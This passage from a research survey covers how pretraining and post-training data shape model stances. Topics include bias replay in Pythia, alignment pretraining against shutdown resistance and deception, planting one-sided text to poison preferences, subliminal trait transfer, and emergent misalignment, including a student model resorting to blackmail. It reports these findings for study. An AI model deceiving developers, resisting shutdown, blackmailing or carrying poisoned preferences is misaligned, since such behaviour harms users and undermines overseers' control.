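Biderman and colleagues used a stricter design to study gender bias in Pythia. They started from checkpoints saved 21 billion tokens before the end of training, for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They then repeated that last 7% of the run with the same text in the same order, but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%. They compared the retrained models with the originals, so only the pronouns differed. Repeating 7% of the run takes about 2,300 processor-hours for the largest model.

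They measured bias with two tests. In WinoBias, the model reads a sentence about two people identified by their jobs, such as a mover asking a librarian where to find some books, and picks "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a less stereotyped version.

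Bias fell on both tests at every model size. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. The models' general ability to predict text, measured on a separate test, fell only slightly.

Part of the fall in WinoBias scores might come from models learning to answer "her" every time. Such a model would score about 0.5 if the test has equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, which would look like an absence of bias. That can't easily explain the largest model's score, which fell below 0.5, so that model probably did change how it links jobs to pronouns. Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the fluctuations in CrowS-Pairs scores during training are real or come from an unreliable test.

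The models had also already trained on the original pronouns before the replay. They trained for 300 billion tokens on the version of the Pile without near-duplicates, which has 207 billion, so by the last 7% of training they were on their second pass through the same documents. The experiment therefore measures how far recent text can override earlier text. A model trained on the altered pronouns from the beginning might have ended up with a different bias.

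### Training from scratch without text about AI

Grosse and colleagues had traced an assistant's refusal to accept shutdown to science fiction about machines, but they did not retrain a model without such stories. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came close to doing so. They studied misalignment, meaning behaviour such as deceiving developers, seeking power or resisting shutdown. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, that differed only in their training text about AI:

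- The *unfiltered* model trained on ordinary web text.
- For the *filtered* model, they removed documents that discussed AI, or that mentioned intelligent machines such as the film computer HAL 9000 in a negative way. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining documents.
- Two further models trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems facing a high-stakes decision. In one set the AI behaved badly, and in the other it behaved well.

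The test had 4,174 scenarios, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each type for every question in one part of the test and none for the other part.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
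|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model only weakly preferred the aligned one. The rise to 51% brought it to chance, but there was no rise on the questions without matching documents. Removing text about AI and adding positive documents had much larger effects, and both also appeared on those questions.

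Removing about 50 billion tokens lowered misaligned choices by 14 points in the first part of the test, while adding 5.5 billion tokens lowered them by 36. This matters for tracing opinions because text that can change a model's stance when a developer adds it isn't necessarily the text that originally produced the stance. A company could probably make a model favour open borders by adding enough synthetic opinion columns, but that wouldn't explain why the model had leaned one way before.

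The effects changed after Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on positive documents 9%. Even the model trained on negative documents ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If something similar happens with opinions, a researcher who measured only the base model could be wrong about the direction of the effect on the finished chatbot.

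Tice and colleagues also tested timing by training models that received about 500 million synthetic tokens only near the end of training, either during midtraining or in a short stage of continued pretraining. Documents added later changed base models' choices more, even though there was only a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, the trend was less clear. Models given positive documents throughout chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, and those given them in continued pretraining did so 15.2% of the time. The political shifts Feng and colleagues measured are therefore probably larger than the same posts would have caused if scattered through RoBERTa's original corpus.

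Each condition had only one run, because a run took about 20,000 processor-hours. The chance variation between runs is therefore unknown, although it is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%. The test measures only choices between two prepared answers about AI. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a contested political issue such as immigration.

### A trace of one-sided text

Poisoning means deliberately planting text in training data to change how a model behaves. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a very small amount of one-sided text could give a model a preference that survives post-training.

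They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, in which they planted a small amount of text favouring one of two rival companies. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to a new text praising the favoured company than to the same text with the names swapped, so 50% means no preference. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without any planted text. The table shows the results when planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

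| Parameters | Base model, nothing planted | Base model, text planted | After SFT, nothing planted | After SFT, text planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The planted text moved the base models by 19 to 21 points at every size. A hundredth as much text still moved them by 3 to 11 points, and the larger models moved more. After SFT, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, but the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test texts for each pair of companies, the few remaining points may be noise.

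The experiment shows that a very small share of a corpus can determine a base model's preference when the rest of the corpus contains little opposing text. The models trained without planted text were close to indifferent between the companies. A corpus already contains many arguments on both sides of immigration, so the same share of planted text would probably move a model less on that issue. The test texts also closely resembled the planted ones. The models were far smaller than commercial chatbots, and Graf and colleagues did not test preference optimization.

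### Preferences learned from lists of numbers

All these experiments changed documents whose content had an obvious connection to the behaviour. This connection isn't always there. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pick up a preference from text that has nothing to do with it. They described the main experiment in more detail in the journal *Nature*, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026):

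1. *Teacher.* They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers.
2. *Filter.* They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and punctuation.
3. *Student.* They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without mentioning owls.
4. *Test.* They asked the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

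The student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect. The method also worked for other animals and for trees, and with computer code instead of numbers. When Cloud and colleagues put the same lists into the model's prompt instead of training on them, its preference didn't change, so the effect didn't come from a message the model could read in the numbers.

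A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its tendency to name owls is *a*, and its tendency to write a certain number is *a* + *b*. Training a teacher to prefer owls raises *a* by 0.1, which also raises its tendency to write the number by 0.1. A student with the same starting parameters then learns to copy the teacher's numbers. Both parameters affect the number equally, so training raises each by 0.05. The student's tendency to name owls therefore rises by 0.05, although it trained only on numbers. If the number depended on *b* and a third parameter *c* instead, copying it would not change the student's tendency to name owls.

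Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for one small training step. The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the teacher's change in parameters, and let *J* be the table of how strongly each output depends on each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, and a step of size η moves the student's parameters by

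η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

The dot product of the student's update with Δ is η‖*J*Δ‖², which is never negative. So unless the product is zero, which is rare, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever text it is copying.

The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. In the *Nature* experiments, preferences passed between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same parameters.

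#### How robust the effect is

Later tests have given conflicting results on how general this is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. In their experiments with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect was strongest at a medium number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

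The effect also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student model taught to prefer wolves named them 50.4% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as the fine-tuning, but 12.9% when the test left them out. Before fine-tuning, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all 160 million parameters of a Pythia model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting parameters, training text, sizes and designs. They repeated the experiment with many training settings. The table gives the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median rise in the probability of the taught animal among those students.

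| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different document order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same document order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and document order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| A Pythia model and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

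Tang and colleagues' strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also made the student worse at predicting text in general. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is usually small without one.

Tang and colleagues also tested where in the data the preference lies. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order but still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Much of the preference can lie in how often ordinary items occur, which no one would notice by reading a single document.

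#### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Lists of numbers are unlike most training text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 factual sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

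Compared with training on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction, the preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and the preference for eagles by 11.1. The effects for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls was not significant.

In a follow-up experiment, the dolphin-loving model paraphrased sentences hostile to dolphins, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." Training on these paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. The equivalent test with eagles raised the preference for eagles by 12.8 points. Paraphrases of the same hostile sentences by a model without a preference had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of the animal don't explain the result.

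This finding is the most awkward one for anyone looking for opinionated documents. Ceron and colleagues' method would have labelled the hostile sentences as opposing dolphins, although they made the student like dolphins more. A keyword search would find the sentences, but someone reading them would draw the wrong conclusion about their effect. An influence score might do better, because it compares the parameter changes that come from training, whatever the text is about.

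Reading such data is also a poor way to detect it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) tested methods for distinguishing number lists written by an owl-loving model from those written by a train-loving model. Each method was scored by how often it ranked a random example of one type above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Two language models asked to classify groups of 30 lists scored 0.61 and 0.68, while a method based on the probability a base model assigned to the lists scored 0.96. The same method scored only 0.70 at distinguishing the owl-loving model's lists from those of a model with no instruction.

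These results apply to text that a language model wrote, so they are not evidence that a newspaper's recipes carry its editorial line into a model. They matter more for synthetic text, such as the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the corpus that the K2 Team described. If the model that generated a corpus of science explanations leaned left, a model trained on it might acquire some of that lean, especially if the two models were closely related. Researchers have mostly tested preferences for animals and trees, so the size of any effect on political stances is unknown.

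### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on narrow examples changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Cloud and colleagues used this method.

Cloud and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and added two controls. One copy trained on secure code, and another trained on flawed code where each request explicitly asked for the flaws. Both stayed aligned, so flawed code alone does not explain the change in the model's behaviour. Presumably the harm came from examples where an assistant slipped flaws into the code without being asked.

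They then combined the two effects. The misaligned model wrote lists of numbers, and they removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A student trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored" about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. A student trained instead on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for controls.

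The same kind of spread can occur without harmful examples. Nief and colleagues mention an experiment in which models fine-tuned on centuries-old bird names sometimes behaved like people from that period. Such a model might also express old-fashioned views about women or empire, and a search of its fine-tuning data for political text would find none.

A document's effect also depends on the model trained on it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment spread unevenly across test questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This fits Rosser and Lee's suspicion that fine-tuning on coding problems only brought out a liberal lean their model had already learned. A researcher who deleted the coding problems and saw the lean disappear could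 easily mistake those problems for the source of the lean.

Emergent misalignment might be rarer in ordinary training than in these experiments. The fine-tuning sets contained thousands of examples with the same unusual feature, while in a pretraining corpus such examples are scattered among billions of other documents. Post-training data are more like the fine-tuning sets, because they are much smaller than a pretraining corpus and contain many examples of an assistant behaving in similar ways.

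## When in training a stance appears

Most researchers cannot afford to retrain a large model on altered data, but if its developer has released checkpoints, they can ask each one the same contested questions and see where the answers change. Suppose 50 of 100 replies from the base model support higher immigration, compared with 70 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 71 from the finished assistant. Nearly all of the change happened during SFT, so a researcher can start with the SFT data rather than the trillions of tokens of pretraining data.

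This comparison narrows the search to a training stage but doesn't identify the documents responsible. It also doesn't show how much the earlier stages contributed, because the same SFT examples might have shifted a different base model's stance less, or in the opposite direction.

### Answers about immigration during fine-tuning

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) followed four base models through post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They selected the questions from prompts by people in 75 countries and dropped those that only ask for facts. For example, they would keep a question about whether to stop immigration but drop one about the current immigration rate.

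At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates into three probabilities per topic. Two of them checked 100 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. They tracked each probability with two measures:

- *Drift magnitude* is the change in the probability between the start and the end of a training stage.
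- *Drift time* is the share of the stage's steps that pass before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

They fine-tuned each base model separately on two public datasets. WildChat provided about 256,000 English conversations between real users and GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. Alpaca provided about 47,000 instructions with answers, which an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from 175 human-written examples. Both datasets mainly teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

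Training on WildChat mostly made the smaller Llama model take a side on immigration less often. It raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca shifted its answers from opposition toward support. The probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Since the probabilities of the three stances add up to 1, the probability of an opposing answer must have fallen by about 0.16.

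The datasets differ in the same way. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples that most resembled the test questions were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Both runs started from the same base model, so the choice of dataset must have caused the difference in results. The mix of stances is a less certain cause, because the datasets also differ in size, subject matter and style.

The speed of the change matters for tracing. Training ran through WildChat three times, so 9% of the steps covered about a quarter of the conversations, once each. If a quarter was enough to produce the change, the remaining conversations probably had the same effect, and deleting any one of them would have made little difference.

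### Why preference data often changes little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs of answers each. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). PPO first trains a separate model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model. SimPO resembles DPO but does not use the starting model as a reference, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

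They conclude that preference optimization on these datasets causes little or no drift, but their figures vary by method. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18 and support for action on climate change by 0.27, both more than the 0.15 that training on Alpaca had added. DPO raised them by only 0.02 and 0.01.

Their explanation for the small changes is that the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar positions and differ in length, tone or wording. The DPO formula shows why such pairs teach little about values. For a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, the loss is

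−ln σ(β[(ln π(*y*₊) − ln π₀(*y*₊)) − (ln π(*y*₋) − ln π₀(*y*₋))])

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer during training, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If both answers argue for more immigration, a change that makes this position more likely raises both log-probabilities by about the same amount. The two increases cancel inside the square brackets, so the loss barely changes and training does not favour the position.

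To test this explanation, they had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one with the supportive answers marked as preferred and the other with the opposing answers marked as preferred. The table shows how much training raised the probability of the preferred stance in the smaller Llama model, which had already trained on WildChat.

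| Method | Immigration, supportive answers preferred | Immigration, opposing answers preferred | Abortion, supportive answers preferred | Abortion, opposing answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

When the preferred and rejected answers differed widely, DPO could push a mostly neutral model to either side. The researchers argue that DPO strengthens an existing stance more readily than it reverses one, but on these two topics the difference is small or in the opposite direction. They attribute the contrast between the three methods to differences in their formulas, but DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two, which could explain part of the contrast.

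The effect also depended on the starting model. The same anti-immigration data raised opposition to immigration by 0.46 in this Llama model but by only 0.16 in the smaller Qwen model.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mix of opinions directly. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and built 11 fine-tuning sets in which the share of Democratic answers ran from 0% to 100%. Each model's score was

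agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which it gave the Democratic and the Republican majority's answer. The models exaggerated the mix they trained on. On the questions covered in training, a set with 70% Democratic answers produced a score above 0.7. On other political questions the scores moved the same way, but less.

They then tried to undo these leanings in 11 Llama models whose scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix brought every model back to an even score, while DPO on a balanced mix left them close to where they had started. This supports the view that SFT can overwrite a stance that DPO tends to preserve. But every training example here contained an opinion question, whereas Ceron and colleagues found that only about 2.5% of Olmo 3's post-training documents leaned left or right.

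SFT also seems to matter most in Gemini, a current commercial model family. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind, reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the released models on safety tests. The tests covered traits such as cheating on programming tasks and refusing harmless requests, not political stances, and the team attributes this behavior to pretraining and SFT together.

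### The base model that already leans

Ceron and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In the newest version of their study, Olmo 3's base model has the same stances as its later checkpoints, and post-training changes only how strong they are. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises the disagreement, noting that base models often look politically neutral and fine-tuned ones lean left, yet the leanings are already present in the pretraining data.

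Some of the disagreement comes from what the two tests count. Ceron and colleagues score agreement and disagreement with statements, while Bhatia and colleagues let models answer freely and count neutrality as a stance of its own. Suppose a model gives 100 free answers about immigration before and after SFT, with these invented results:

| | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Support among answers that take a side |
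|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54 | 10 | 36 | 60% |
| After SFT | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60% |

The free-answer test shows a drift of 0.40 toward neutrality, but a test that forces the model to choose a side might show no change.

Something like this seems to happen in real models. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on politicians' social media posts. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Gemma's agreement score, used to judge how consistent a stance is, fell from 60.8% to 49.5%. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, the score was almost the same in both versions, at 67.8% and 68.2%.

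Alpaca's effect on Llama doesn't fit this pattern, because Alpaca changed the balance between the two sides. The base model could still have leaned the same way already, since Alpaca moved Llama toward greater support for immigration, and Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 leans in that direction.

#### Weak answers from base models

Base models answer questions unreliably. Ceron and colleagues found no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policies in Olmo 3's base model and on four in Pythia. The models may have no lean on those policies, or they may have one that the test doesn't bring out.

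Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows that the same internal information can lead to different answers before and after post-training, though for factual judgements and not political ones. He asked base models whether statements were true, including statements with a negation. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could separate true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use that information in their answers until after post-training. On another task, telling human writing from AI writing, post-training made the answers worse on average.

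In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of Olmo 3 checkpoints for directions that correspond to personality traits such as malice, sycophancy and rudeness. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Adding a direction from an early checkpoint to the finished assistant's activations still made the assistant express that trait more. They conclude that pretraining creates these traits and that post-training mostly strengthens or weakens them, with DPO doing most of the weakening.

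Their evidence shows that the base model could already express a trait, but not that it tended to. A model trained on millions of web pages can argue either side of the immigration debate, so finding a direction for each side in the base model would not show which side the assistant will take.

#### Preferences between countries

The strongest evidence that stances appear in post-training concerns opinions of countries. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and chat versions of seven open-weight models from American, French and Chinese companies. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order of the options, and also asked which country had acted less justifiably.

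Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Qwen 2.5 changed the most and was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. On average, its odds of choosing China corresponded to a 46% chance in the base model and 95% in the chat model. In six of the seven families, the shift from base to chat model went in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. Coin tosses would give a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight.

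Bladon and Bent claim more in their title than their evidence supports. They acknowledge that base models may have preferences that a multiple-choice test doesn't reveal, and that post-training may only allow the test to detect them. The companies also don't publish enough about post-training to show which part of it changed the answers. It could have been the examples, the ratings or a rule about refusals, so "the humans" and "the data" are not mutually exclusive explanations.

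#### Base models that have already seen an assistant

Pretraining and post-training are also less distinct than the argument requires. Olmo 3's base model had already trained on instruction data during midtraining, so the lean that Ceron and colleagues measured could have come partly from that data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it.

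This can't explain everything, because Falcon 2's base model, for which Ceron and colleagues list only a web corpus as pretraining data, leans in largely the same direction as Olmo 3's. A useful check would be to test the public Olmo 3 checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage, before midtraining, on the same political statements.

### Changing one stage and keeping the other

Bhatia and colleagues kept the base model fixed and changed the SFT data. They didn't study pretraining, and pointed instead to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which varied the pretraining data. That study trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from Olmo 3's pretraining mix. For about 10% of the documents, another language model wrote a short first-person comment that judged the content by a set of written principles. One model trained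 on these comments from the beginning, another only during the last phase of pretraining, and a third trained without them. All three then went through identical SFT.

In moral dilemmas, the model trained on the comments from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two models ranked learning and creativity highest. The first model also chose harmful options less often, but adding the comments late did not have this effect. The advantage of adding the comments early rather than late was about 4 percentage points in a smaller test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, compared with 19 in the larger test.

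Both pretraining and SFT can affect a model's stances, so a stance may not come from a single stage. The three models ended up with different values, so SFT alone did not determine them. Pretraining alone did not either, because fine-tuning one base model on WildChat produced different stances than fine-tuning it on Alpaca.

How much of an early influence survives depends on later training. The SFT answers in the main experiment expressed the same principles as the comments, and Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when the SFT data didn't match. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training a model to be helpful eroded the compassion for animals it had acquired in midtraining, while training it on coding preserved that compassion. Similarly, Rosser and Lee found that a model fine-tuned only on coding problems still showed a liberal lean.

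The timing results are harder to reconcile. Tice and colleagues found that documents about AI changed base models' choices more when they came late in pretraining, but this difference was less clear after post-training. Minder and colleagues tested models only after SFT, and their comments appeared throughout ordinary text instead of in separate documents. Neither group tested political opinions.

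### Overall tendency and particular questions

A study of sycophancy suggests another way in which both sides could be right. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then disagreed, or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Their measure of yielding is

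yielding = P(verdict changes after the user disagrees) − P(verdict changes after a neutral remark)

The subtraction matters because models often change their answers when given no reason to. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B changed its answer after a neutral remark with probability 0.46.

Most of the models already yielded before post-training, but the timing varied. In Olmo 3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. In the smallest Apertus model, yielding stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across the models, post-training changed the total by a median of 0.11, in either direction.

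Base models, however, were mostly poor predictors of which questions the finished models would yield on. Huang and Cai measured how well each checkpoint predicted the finished model's pattern, beyond what its behaviour after neutral remarks predicted. A score of 0 means the checkpoint added nothing, and 1 means it predicted the pattern perfectly. The base models' median score was 0.03. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, SFT checkpoints scored between 0.39 and 0.89, and DPO checkpoints mostly scored higher. Models that skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning kept much more of the base model's pattern.

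Two assistants built from the same base model can therefore give in to user disagreement on different questions. In the peanut story, the probability that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 when a user disagreed. For Meta's assistant, built from the same Llama base model, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

If political stances develop in the same way, a base model could share the finished assistant's general lean and still poorly predict its answer on any one policy. Averages over eight policies would then change little during post-training, even as answers to single questions changed. This is only an analogy, because the test used 240 moral stories and a set of factual claims. Huang and Cai also caution that many things change at once between stages, so the checkpoints show when a change happened but not what caused it.

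The result also depends on the test. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that four of five base models almost never followed misleading cues. These four changed only 0.2% to 4% as many answers as their finished versions did. That study counted changed answers, whereas Huang and Cai measured shifts in probability after supplying a verdict.

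### When the trail leads to another model

A researcher can trace Llama's neutral answers on immigration past the training stage to the model that wrote the data. Llama learned them from WildChat, whose answers were written by GPT-3.5. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training data, so outside researchers cannot trace why it declined to take a side. Alpaca's supportive answers came from another OpenAI model, whose training data is also unpublished.

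This problem also affects fully open models. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* describes a sample of Olmo 3's SFT data in which the answers came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Anyone can read those answers and download both models, but neither developer has released its model's training data.

Like Cloud and colleagues, the team tested whether traits pass from a teacher model to a student. They fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. When the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Both habits largely disappeared when the student was trained on the original Olmo 3 answers to the same prompts. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended little on the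 teacher.

The model's doubts about the date came mainly from the 734 prompts where one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the doubts, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that related behaviour in the remaining answers still produces them. Attribution scores for single documents can miss a trait like this.

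A student model can pick up opinions from its teacher in the same way. Liu and colleagues used Llama models with known political leanings to write answers to tasks with no explicit opinion questions. Smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models trained on those answers acquired the same leanings.

A researcher could directly test whether the neutral stance on immigration is inherited from GPT-3.5. They could have GPT-3.5 and several other models answer WildChat's questions, fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each set of answers, and see whether the stance appears only in the copy trained on GPT-3.5's answers.

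## State media traced from web data to commercial chatbots

The training data of closed commercial models such as GPT-3.5 is unpublished, so outside researchers can only gather indirect evidence that it shaped the models' opinions. They can look for a certain kind of text in public corpora, check whether closed models seem to have learned it, and train an open-weight model on it to see how the text affects that model. They can then test whether the closed models behave as that experiment predicts.

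*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May, is the fullest attempt of this kind. It reports six studies that trace news written or controlled by governments. The first five focus on China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, the researchers write that none of the studies "individually could definitively prove our claim" but that together they make a compelling argument. Their case therefore depends on how well the studies fill each other's gaps.

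### State text in a public corpus

Waight and colleagues first checked whether Chinese state media gets into training data. They used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains news articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripted, and the other contains articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's official study app. They compared both with CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents from five web-crawl datasets.

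*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, sets out the method. A program split every document into words and listed each run of five consecutive words. It then measured how far these runs overlapped with those in the state-coordinated articles, using a score called cosine similarity. If no run occurs twice in the same text, the score is

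similarity = *s* / √(*m* × *n*)

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of runs in the two texts and *s* is the number they share. A document counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2. Two articles of equal length therefore have to share a fifth of their five-word runs. A web page that reproduces a whole state article still matches if it is up to 25 times as long as the article. A page that quotes one sentence usually doesn't match, and neither does a column that makes the government's case in its own words.

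About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% for keywords about the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee. Overall, matching documents were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia.

The comparison with Wikipedia is less informative than it seems, because Wikipedia is one website and state text appears on many. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the wider information environment. It would be more useful to compare state text with Chinese-language text that criticises the government, since a model's stance depends on the balance between the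 two. Some of the matching pages may also reproduce official text to criticise it.

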